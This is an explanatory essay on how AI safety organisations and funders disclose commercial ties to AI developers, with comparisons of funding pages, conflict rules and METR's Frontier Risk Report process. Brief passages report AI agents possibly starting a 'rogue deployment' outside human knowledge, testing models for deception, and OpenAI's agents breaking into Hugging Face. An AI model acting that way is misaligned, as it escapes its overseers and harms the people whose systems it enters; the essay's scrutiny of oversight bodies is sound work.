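# How AI safety organisations disclose their commercial ties, and how outsiders check them

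## The commercial ties of AI safety organisations and why they are disclosed

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Companies, charities and government offices all do this work, and many of them have commercial ties to the AI industry. Some sell services to AI companies, use those companies' products free of charge or own AI shares. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both started with a stated safety mission, are now among the largest AI companies.

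A commercial tie is a relationship through which money, shares, computing power, access to AI models or rights to technology pass between two organisations. Many AI safety organisations publish information about their ties because they ask the public and governments to rely on their judgement of how dangerous AI is. A transparency note is any such document that an organisation publishes by choice, such as a funding page or a conflict-of-interest policy. The law requires other disclosures, such as a US charity's yearly tax return (Form 990) or the papers a company files before it sells shares to the public.

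### The organisations and their legal forms

Developers are companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Of these, only Anthropic and OpenAI began with a safety mission. Evaluators are outside organisations that test developers' models or review their safety claims. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems, and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive their users.

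Research nonprofits do a wider range of work. Epoch AI collects data on AI progress and builds tests for models, FAR.AI does technical safety research, and GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) studies policy. Governments also run safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models and is listed among METR's funders. Philanthropic funders pay for much of the nonprofit work, and one funder can provide most of an organisation's money. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists nine grants since June 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a large US grant-maker, totalling about $47.8 million. All the other donors with published amounts gave roughly $2.2 million combined.

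An organisation's legal form partly determines what outsiders can find out about it. A nonprofit has no owners and may not pay out profits, but it may sell services, hold shares and control a company. A project with no charity of its own can work under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that legally houses it. The sponsor's tax return then includes the project's income, which outsiders may struggle to identify.

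A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is a PBC. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. How much the PBC form adds is open to dispute. The legal scholar Gad Weiss points out in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation already have broad discretion to put safety first, provided they can plausibly justify it as good for shareholders in the long run.

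### The kinds of tie

Shares are the most familiar kind. An investor who buys them gains when the developer's value rises. In a typical start-up the investor also gets a say in the company, since venture investors usually insist on board seats (Fan and Nguyen 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). A convertible note is a loan that the lender can later swap for shares. Amazon has used both with Anthropic. It had invested about $18 billion by October 2026 and held some $6.2 billion of convertible notes, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Amazon and Google both hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. After Anthropic's stock-market listing in November, Amazon owned 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

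A compute commitment is a contract to buy a stated amount of computing power over several years. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Both companies also invest in Anthropic, so money flows in both directions. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission, calls this pattern "circular spending". The partnerships it examined required developers to spend a large part of a cloud company's investment on that company's services, which may reduce how much the investor could lose.

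Anthropic also earns money from sales through its cloud partners. A business can buy Claude models through its existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft account. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

Licences and ownership terms determine who may use technology or research and who controls it afterwards. FTC staff found that the cloud partnerships gave investors varying degrees of access to the intellectual property behind the developers' models. Research organisations face the same issue on a smaller scale. For example, Epoch AI publishes an index of model capabilities that grew out of research Google DeepMind supported, and states that it has full rights over the index.

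In commissioned research, a client pays for a particular piece of work. Epoch AI's clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic, the British government and the investment firm Bridgewater. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models, for OpenAI. This led to a dispute over how late Epoch AI had explained OpenAI's rights to the data.

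AI developers may give evaluators free access to their models and free tokens, the small units of text in which developers meter use. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them, for engineering as well as evaluations. Tokens have a market price, so these free tokens are a gift with monetary value.

Some organisations have ties to an affiliate (a company or charity under common control) or to a spin-off (a new body that grew out of an older one). OpenAI, the best-known example of affiliation, started as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit arm, under the nonprofit's control, to raise money and build products. METR is a non-commercial spin-off that began as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center.

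Finally, both individuals and organisations can hold shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Beth Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI, sold all her OpenAI shares to minimise any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. Epoch AI invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that any gains will come in the scenarios where its work matters most.

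### Why the ties cause concern

A person has a conflict of interest when a financial or personal stake could sway a judgement that others trust them to make fairly, though they may still judge well. The usual remedy for an individual's conflict is recusal, which means keeping that person out of the decision or study. For instance, under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), a staff member with a financial interest in a developer takes no part in evaluating it.

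The more serious worry is a stake held by the whole organisation, because recusal does little to address it. A body that judges or restrains AI development may lose money, or the means to do its work, if it judges strictly. For evaluators, the pressure comes largely through access. Developers decide who can examine their models and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, as the literature review in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) sets out. An evaluator that wants to test a company's next model therefore has a reason not to annoy that company.

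Most of the obvious safeguards leave this reason for disclosure in place. Apollo Research refuses work where payment depends on the outcome. That rule is sensible, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, argues that it is insufficient by itself, because an auditor may still suspect that future contracts or continued access depend on favourable findings. Financial auditing also has a benchmark for when a firm depends too much on one client, typically 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. A specialist AI evaluator could easily exceed it because there are so few leading developers.

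Developers that try to restrain themselves face a different version of the problem. If Anthropic held back a model for safety reasons, it would lose sales and still have to pay for compute. It had about $70.7 billion in purchase commitments and leases falling due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. The company was hardly short of cash, since revenue was growing very fast and the listing brought in over $100 billion, but the figures give a sense of what a long pause might cost.

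The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to help because its trustees gain nothing personally from higher sales. Weiss doubts that this is enough, because whoever controls the money, computing power or knowledge that a start-up needs has influence over it without holding any votes. Even trustees who care only about the public interest may give way if the company would otherwise fail. On that view, Amazon and Google could still have influence even though their shares carry no votes.

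Nonprofits can face similar pressure from donors, particularly those whose wealth depends on AI companies. METR refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading developers. It can evidently afford to, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A smaller group might find this rule much harder to keep.

These ties are hard to cut entirely, partly because the people who understand AI systems best have often worked for the companies that build them. Many hold shares, and excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly concludes that a blanket ban on anyone with past connections to a developer would probably be impractical and undesirable, so safeguards have to rely more on disclosing and managing conflicts. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a compromise in which lead auditors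 hold no direct shares in the company under audit, while others on the team disclose whatever they hold.

Evaluators also disagree about whether to charge developers for their work. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price, because it thinks a functioning evaluation industry has to pay its evaluators. Epoch AI charges at least as much as industry consultants do, to avoid accidentally subsidising its clients. METR relies on donations instead, which avoids making the developer a client, but it still receives free tokens. Under either model, the evaluator needs the developer's permission to look inside. All three organisations therefore have some ties to developers, and these ties matter because independence is a large part of what evaluators offer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor requested, values outside evaluation partly for its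 "lack of commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers. Disclosure lets readers judge how far a given evaluator falls short of that.

### Three questions to ask of a disclosure

People often confuse three questions about a commercial tie: whether its disclosure is complete, whether the disclosure is accurate, and whether the tie changes what the organisation does. As a result, they take a frank funding page as evidence of independence, or a missing entry as evidence of corruption.

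It is hard to judge from a disclosure note whether it is complete, because readers cannot see what was left out. Some omissions are deliberate and harmless. Epoch AI lists only donations of $70,000 or more and warns that it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Other omissions result from secrecy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes relationships with AI companies and funding among the subjects that staff sort into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, so METR may have ties it does not publish. The best way to check a note is to compare it with a document whose contents the organisation did not choose. The FTC began its study because public information and the companies' own press releases "still left gaps" in its staff's understanding of the cloud partnerships.

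To check accuracy, an outsider needs a second record of the same fact. When Anthropic struck a deal with Amazon in April 2026, for example, it called Amazon's cloud its "primary training and cloud provider" for critical work. Its stock-market filing six months later showed a larger minimum commitment to Google, over a shorter period. Both statements may well be true, as "primary" need not refer to spending, but a reader of the announcement alone would probably have guessed the amounts the wrong way round. An accurate statement can also mislead by being incomplete. An evaluator that said it took no money from developers, and stopped there, would be telling the truth while leaving out its free tokens. (METR mentions both.)

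The effect of a tie is the hardest of the three to establish, and even a perfect disclosure would not settle it. The ideal test would compare the verdicts of tied and untied evaluators on the same model, or an organisation's decisions before and after a deal, but this is difficult when only a handful of bodies have access. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), researchers still need to work out when, why and how evaluators can be swayed. A tie might also affect which risks an evaluator chooses to study, and nobody would see that by reading its reports one at a time.

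The kinds of evidence available differ a good deal in which question they help with:

| Kind of evidence | Is the disclosure complete? | Is it accurate? | Does the tie change conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding pages, policies, notes in evaluation reports | Provides the claim to check, but cannot expose its own omissions | Weak without a second record | Gives the rules, with little on whether staff follow them |
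| Company announcements | Usually partial, as the company picks which terms to publish | Weak without a second record | Very little |
| Tax returns and stock-market filings | Strong for whatever the form requires | Strong, since false statements carry legal penalties | Indirect: the sums indicate the size of the incentive |
| Regulators' inquiries and court records | Strong within the subject of the case, narrow outside it | Strong for contracts and other original documents | Sometimes direct, where internal messages give reasons for a decision |
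| Insiders and journalists | Can bring an unlisted tie to light | Depends on the source | Accounts of single decisions, often from one side |
| Research comparing tied and untied bodies | Very little | Very little | The most direct evidence, though much of it comes from other industries |

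## Funding pages and conflict-of-interest policies

An outsider who wants to know who pays for an AI safety organisation usually starts with its website. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives the fullest account of donors and clients. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* includes its tax returns and a policy on paid consulting. METR describes its funding on its "About" page, and GovAI has an undated page on its governance and finances. Apollo Research included some of its conflict-of-interest rules in the norms it published in November 2025. *Transparency and Governance* covers Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies founded with civil society groups and universities and that still takes company money.

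Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* is a public summary of the staff rules at the grant-maker, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the British government's register for the investor who became chair of what is now the AI Security Institute in June 2023. Members of public boards must declare private interests that might conflict with their duties. The register is a useful comparison because none of the other seven documents names any individual's shares.

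In the table, a dash means that the document leaves the point out. The organisation may still have a rule on it somewhere else.

| | FAR.AI | Epoch AI | METR | Apollo Research | GovAI | Partnership on AI | Coefficient Giving | UK register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors named | – | Yes, above the threshold | Many | – | Main institutions | Founding companies | – | – |
| Amounts | Only through tax returns | All but one donor | – | – | "Majority" from one funder | None for the founding grants | – | None |
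| Reporting threshold | – | $70,000 for donations, $30,000 for contracts | – | – | – | – | $50 for gifts to staff | – |
| Income from developers | Up to 10% of revenue | Yes, clients named without amounts | None | Market rate, whatever the result | No donations from for-profits | Yearly unearmarked gifts | – | – |
| Free access | – | – | Significant free tokens, no value given | – | – | – | – | – |
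| Staff shareholdings | – | – | – | Holders stay out of the evaluation | – | – | No trading in companies on a restricted list | Main ones named, most sold |
| Recusal | – | – | – | Yes | Yes, in two grades | – | Case by case | Yes |
| Right to publish | Kept, with exceptions | Seeks full editorial independence | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ownership of work | May pass to the client | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

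The rows for free access and ownership of work are almost empty. Anyone who tests an unreleased model needs some kind of access from its developer, so evaluators with blanks in the access row probably have ties they didn't mention. Other blanks may only mean that the details are on another page. METR's summary, for example, links to a longer conflict-of-interest policy.

These pages can also be out of date. GovAI's page refers to Open Philanthropy by its old name and describes the charity Effective Ventures as a temporary fiscal sponsor, so GovAI's rules may well have changed since it was written. METR avoids this problem in its account of its confidentiality measures, which ends with the date when it was accurate.

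### Rules on taking developers' money

FAR.AI sells consulting to developers but caps the income at 10% of its yearly revenue. Money from charities acting on a developer's behalf counts towards the cap, so a company could not avoid it by paying through its own foundation. The cap is stricter than the benchmark in financial auditing, which limits dependence on a single client, because it applies to all for-profit developers together.

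The amount a percentage cap allows grows with the budget, though. With $9 million from other sources, FAR.AI could take up to $1 million from developers, and with $27 million it could take up to $3 million. FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, so the amount the cap allows has probably risen substantially.

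FAR.AI also promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for for-profit developers. Its transparency page had no such figure in August 2026, and FAR.AI does not appear to have published one elsewhere. The fraction may be tiny, or even zero, but for now outsiders have to trust that FAR.AI is keeping to the cap. The tax returns for 2022 to 2024, which FAR.AI posts on the same page, are the obvious place to look next.

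FAR.AI is unusually open about the terms it offers clients. It may sign a non-disclosure agreement and give the client the intellectual property in the work, and it often cannot comment publicly on such work, including its tests of models before release. It keeps the right to publish insights that contain nothing confidential, and has turned down contracts that restricted this. It will withhold a finding to prevent harm, such as a weakness the developer has yet to fix, but not merely to protect a company from competitors. It also refuses any agreement that would limit its freedom to comment on publicly available models. A reader can therefore treat FAR.AI's silence about a public model as its own choice, but can infer very little from its silence about an unreleased one.

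Apollo Research mentions no cap. It refuses pay that depends on results and, outside its evaluation contracts, takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The ban on grants makes sense because a grant comes with no defined task, so nobody could compare its size with the value of the work. The ban on investments has mattered more since January 2026, when Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which can sell shares. It is harder to check whether the fees are at market value, because the norms list neither clients nor prices, and there are so few developers and evaluators that there is hardly a market to compare them with.

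Epoch AI also accepts developers as clients. It says it prefers partners whose decisions affect the course of AI and from whom it can learn. It gives priority to work that it can release publicly, and considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. Some work stays private, such as advice to governments on sensitive subjects. Epoch AI puts any profit back into its mission, mostly into its public research. It also commits to disclosing all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, which readers may want to compare with the history of FrontierMath.

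METR has tightened its rule on donations from AI companies' employees over time. An earlier fundraising post said METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026, METR told the AI news site Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and that in practice it was much stricter than this (*Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*). By December, METR's *Why donate?* had the present, wider exclusion, which extends to gifts made "at the direction of" a leading developer's employees.

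The words "at the direction of" matter because wealthy people often give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity. The donor pays in and later recommends where the money should go, so legally the gift comes from the charity. A rule that covered only gifts made by employees could miss these gifts. Epoch AI's list includes three of them.

The exclusion does not cover free use of models. In the same fundraising post, METR acknowledged that this is a conflicting incentive and said that several developers let it use their models for research outside evaluations. Refusing free access would presumably mean paying the developers, which would make METR their customer instead.

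Each for-profit partner of the Partnership on AI makes a yearly contribution that legally counts as an unearmarked charitable donation, so no company can pay for a particular programme. Companies and nonprofits hold equal numbers of board seats, and directors do not decide the results of individual projects. These rules make it fairly hard for a single company to get a report changed, but they protect less against pressure from the companies as a group, which could still stop giving. GovAI states on an undated page that it accepts no donations from for-profit organisations, which leaves open whether it would accept a paid contract from one.

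### The argument over paid evaluation

Apollo Research argues for charging clients mainly as a way to build a profession like those in larger, well-established industries. FAR.AI shares Epoch AI's worry about subsidising clients. Both rely largely on charitable funding, so donors would be subsidising some of the richest companies in the world. This argument seems strong to the extent that the developer would otherwise have bought the service, but it is weaker for a test that the public wants and the developer does not especially want.

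Donations also have limits as a way to fund a whole industry. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the purpose. METR said in its fundraising post that the money it could raise constrained its recruiting to some degree. It checks developers' arguments that their models are safe. These arguments are becoming more complex and depend on details of training, so METR needs researchers who could otherwise work for the developers, and it has to compete with what those companies pay.

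METR refuses fees because its verdicts are useful only if people believe them. It also says independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research. An evaluator funded by contracts has to spend much of its time on what clients ask for, and clients may not ask about the risks that would embarrass them most.

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes a significant risk of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, even if their bias is unconscious. It gives the example of financial auditing before the 2008 crisis and notes that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. Its contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and GovAI, though they do not necessarily agree with every claim.

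The two camps are closer than their rules suggest. Apollo describes charging fees as an interim arrangement until the field is mature enough for other mechanisms. They mostly disagree about what to do until then, which depends on how much pressure fees add to the pressure of needing access. If nearly all the pressure comes from needing access, METR gives up useful income and gains little. But an evaluator that depends on fees could lose both its access and its income if it angered a developer, whereas METR would still have its donors and could probably survive publishing at least one harsh report. There seems to be little evidence on whether this makes a practical difference.

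Several proposals would have developers pay without choosing whom they pay. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists industry levies, funds run by regulators, and payment by insurers or by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. It finds insurers particularly promising because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, started by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A common fund would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer, but if the industry body ran it, they might still hesitate to reach conclusions that all its members disliked. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends none of these models yet because there is little evidence on how well they work, but it calls for progress towards alternative funding models by the end of 2026. None of the organisations' own notes mentions income from such a scheme.

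*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluators and funders behind 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. The developers did 68% of these evaluations themselves, and others did the remaining 166 or so. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some of them received money from the developers they were helping to evaluate. These findings rely on what evaluators and funders chose to disclose, so the number of paid relationships could well be higher.

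### What Epoch AI's figures allow

Epoch AI publishes enough numbers for a reader to do some arithmetic. These are the totals for every donor whose gifts have a stated amount, from June 2022 to October 2026:

| Donor | Listed total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
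| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Total | $50,056,707 | 100% |

Schmidt Sciences, which paid for a pilot of a new set of mathematics problems, is missing because Epoch AI gives no amount for it. Donations below $70,000 and all contract income are missing too. Coefficient Giving's share would fall below half only if the missing income exceeded $45.6 million, which seems unlikely for an organisation that describes itself as relying mainly on donors. The result also doesn't depend on the latest grant, of $22.7 million in October 2026, because Coefficient's share of everything listed before that month is about 93%.

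The same exercise isn't possible for developers, because the page lists three entries for OpenAI, three for Google DeepMind and one each for xAI and Anthropic, all without amounts. If each of the eight contracts were worth $30,000, they would total $240,000, or about half a percent of the listed donations. If they averaged $700,000, developers would have supplied about 10% of the combined total, the level at which FAR.AI's cap would apply. Counting income from other clients would lower that percentage somewhat. Either figure is consistent with what Epoch AI has published. The Anthropic entry is for a "small pilot", so that contract was probably cheap.

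Readers also can't work out how dependent Epoch AI was on a funder in a particular year, because it gives the month of each grant but not the period the grant is meant to cover. The $22.7 million could be for one year or several. Readers can be fairly confident that Epoch AI would be in serious trouble without Coefficient Giving, but they can't tell whether losing OpenAI as a client would have a noticeable effect.

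### Rules for individuals

Apollo Research has a single recusal rule for financial interests, while GovAI's rules depend on how strong the conflict is. Someone with a moderate conflict stays out of the decision, and someone with a strong one must also avoid giving opinions that could bias it. The stricter rule is sensible because a respected colleague can influence a decision without voting on it. GovAI gives the example of its founder, Allan Dafoe, who chaired its advisory board while working at DeepMind, and says this dual role needs careful attention. It does not define "moderate" or "strong", so an outsider could not tell which rule applied to Dafoe.

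Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology went further with Ian Hogarth. He held investments in four companies within the scope of his new job as chair: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three, as well as his stake in Faculty, which was outside that scope. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal gain from them. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share what he learned as chair with his outside business contacts.

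The department fixed the sale price at the value of his Anthropic holding on the date of his appointment, in June 2023, regardless of when the sale took place. This kept him from profiting from any rise in Anthropic's value between taking the job and selling, when his institute's work could affect the company's reputation.

The register does not give amounts, buyers or dates of sale. It mentions other financial interests of Hogarth's, and investments by his wife, that the department considered irrelevant to the institute, but it does not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check that judgement. Hogarth remained a partner at the investment firm Plural but recused himself from its decisions about companies within the institute's scope, with an exception that lets him hold a passive minority interest through a collective fund. His listed term ran until December 2025, but the register's last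 update was in February of that year.

### Funders and their ties to Anthropic

Epoch AI's reliance on one donor, Coefficient Giving, would matter less if that donor had no connection with the companies Epoch AI studies. Coefficient's conflict-of-interest policy covers the connections of its staff. Grant investigators list relationships and financial interests that overlap with their work, including ties to relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list and recommends a remedy, which can range from telling the other people who approve the grant to bringing in an independent reviewer or full recusal. Coefficient generally discourages its staff from sitting on grantees' boards, and forbids them to trade in companies on a restricted list.

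These rules suit a case in which the investigator's friend runs the charity applying for money. They fit a friend at Anthropic less well, because Anthropic is not the applicant. The friendship might still make the investigator warmer towards a charity that praises Anthropic than towards one that campaigns against it. Staff are asked to disclose "any other interests where a conflict of interest may arise", and a careful person would include such a friendship, but another might not. Open Philanthropy's earlier version gave examples, such as a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. The current summary omits them and adds the guidance on boards, though the full internal policy may well contain both.

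The best-known tie involves Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. Transformer reports that he is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, and now works at Anthropic. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.) *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay, dates his move to January 2025. It found no evidence that his job has influenced Coefficient's grants, but argues that no mechanism exists to prevent this. That claim goes too far, because the staff disclosure rules are a partial mechanism, although outsiders cannot see how Coefficient applies them. The essay also inconsistently gives $336 million as Coefficient's spending on AI safety in one place and on all causes in another.

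A larger connection may come from donations by Anthropic's founders and employees. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many other employees plan to give as well. Transformer valued the pledge at $37.8 billion in March 2026, and it would be worth close to $120 billion at the price of Anthropic's stock-market listing in November. The pledge is not legally binding, but if the money arrives, much of it could go to charities that judge Anthropic. The company's safety policy, as revised in February 2026, recommends outside review by bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led that revision, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing.

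Some of these gifts could pass through Coefficient Giving, which now runs funds that other large donors can join. A charity's funding page would presumably list such a gift under Coefficient's name, so readers would not learn that it came from an Anthropic employee. METR's exclusion of donations "at the direction of" such employees might not cover the gift if Coefficient's staff had chosen the recipient.

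Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it in order to serve Anthropic's interests. A refusal alone is weak evidence of this, since any funder turns down many applicants. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, rejected the general charge of bias in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said, and he did not think Coefficient had the same personal stakes as the companies. He also said he had basically no idea how much Anthropic's employees would give.

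The question also matters when the company under review is not Anthropic. After OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to analyse the attack. Coefficient helped Redwood get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025. If Coefficient leaned towards Anthropic, OpenAI would have reason to worry about using Redwood. OpenAI chose it anyway, which suggests that it was not very worried or had few good alternatives.

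### What the notes usually leave out

Contract values are the most common omission. Epoch AI names its clients without amounts, Apollo Research's norms list no clients, and METR has not put a price on its free tokens. Evaluators have an ordinary commercial reason to withhold fees, since publishing them would weaken their position in the next negotiation. But an organisation could publish the share of its income that comes from developers without revealing any single price, and FAR.AI has promised to do so. METR could estimate the value of its tokens from developers' published list prices.

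Confidentiality terms also limit disclosure. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that evaluators generally work under privately negotiated contracts, and that the public sometimes does not learn who the evaluator was. Under METR's internal rules, for example, staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its maker the "playful-panda lab" even when both speakers know which company it is. They should not confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because a few such denials would let outsiders work out by elimination which models it can access. When they comment on developers, they must rely on public information alone, and they should avoid sweeping comparisons outside official publications.

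These rules make sense because a developer whose plans leaked would probably stop sharing them. But they also mean that a reader can conclude nothing from METR's silence about a company. Publishing the terms themselves, including who can delay or veto a report, would help. OpenAI has released excerpts from its testing agreements. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR helped found in December 2025, has a standard that requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

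The notes also include little about what individuals own. Readers can learn from Apollo's recusal rule that nobody with a stake took part in an evaluation, but not how many people stepped aside or whether they were senior. Coefficient does not publish its disclosure lists, and Epoch AI does not name the companies in its own share portfolio or give the sums. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, which would make evaluators' disclosures more like what the British government published about Hogarth. Index funds would need separate treatment, because now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, many people may come to own a small stake in it without having chosen to. Coefficient leaves such funds out of its rules on personal investments.

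Funding pages and conflict-of-interest policies almost entirely omit funders' own stakes in developers. Coefficient's policy applies to its team members. Most of Coefficient's money has come from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, whose foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The policy does not cover what the couple or the foundation own, so a grantee's readers cannot tell from it whether the donors would gain or lose from a finding about a particular company.

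Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and is the main funder of SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies on safety. Anthropic consistently comes first in those ratings, though SaferAI has marked it down three times, which is some evidence against favouritism. Epoch AI's funding page lists a $600,000 gift from Tallinn without mentioning his investment in Anthropic. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to funding for METR. METR's published donation rule would bar a gift from a junior engineer at Anthropic, but it does not mention people who have invested in the company.

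## What evaluators disclose in individual reports

METR's funding rules are the same whichever company it examines, but the terms of each examination vary widely. One developer may give it access to an unreleased model and leave it free to publish, while another may let it see far more but delete most of what it writes. Readers can learn which terms applied only if the report on that examination includes them.

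A report can disclose who paid, what the developer let the evaluator see, who could delete text, who read drafts, and whether anyone with a stake in the developer took part. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works about AI evaluation, turns points like these into a checklist that covers the auditor's identity, the resources available, the integrity of the process, the mechanisms for review, and the scope and method of the test. METR has promised to disclose in each assessment any conflict of interest that it could not remove. Apollo Research makes no such promise in its published norms, although it refuses work that would misrepresent its results.

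Early evaluations disclosed very little. METR's team tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model under non-disclosure agreements and had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. METR later wrote that nobody should consider these tests audits. The team never had the final version of GPT-4 and could not train the model further, as OpenAI acknowledged in its system card.

### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

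METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is unusually open about its own process. It assesses whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop.

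Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR also ran its own tests and used public sources.

METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could publish, and could delete or anonymise any of them. The public report covers all four together, and METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them, so the report will probably be of little help in judging which company is safest.

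The report opens with a "redaction summary statement", in which METR says that, except where noted, no company removed anything important to the conclusions. This is more useful than black bars, which don't show whether the missing text matters. But it relies on METR's judgement of what is important, which METR admits is subjective. METR explains in a footnote that it flagged deletions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies also removed a number of interesting supporting details without any flag. The statement covers only deletions, not facts that a company never gave METR.

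METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy a week before the planned publication date. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. It did not ask for their approval, so they could not block conclusions they disliked. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit reports for approval.

The summary does not identify the edits that followed the companies' comments. METR (2026) was more open about this in a review, published earlier the same month, of part of Anthropic's February risk report. It released both its original review and an updated one that reflected corrections it expected Anthropic to make. An appendix describes the differences, and METR recommends that readers use the original.

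### The option to leave without public notice

A company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's findings about itself and then withdraw.

METR's report names four participating companies, but readers cannot tell whether any others took part and withdrew, because the report would name the same four either way. Amazon, for example, has worked with METR on pilot risk assessments but is not among the four. METR may not have invited it, or it may have declined or left partway through. There is no evidence that it left, but outsiders cannot rule that out. Asking METR's staff would not help much, given their confidentiality rules.

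Companies with the worst results have the most reason to withdraw from a report. If METR assessed ten companies, found serious problems at three, and two of those three withdrew, the public would read about eight companies, one of them with serious problems. The apparent rate would be about 13% instead of 30%, even if every sentence in the report were correct.

Without the option to withdraw, however, there might have been no report. Participation was voluntary, and METR had no established template to show companies. A company that gives outsiders access to its strongest unreleased models, without knowing what they will find, will naturally want to be able to withdraw. A company that withdrew late would still know what METR had found and could fix it. Four of the largest developers stayed, which limits how much withdrawals could have hidden.

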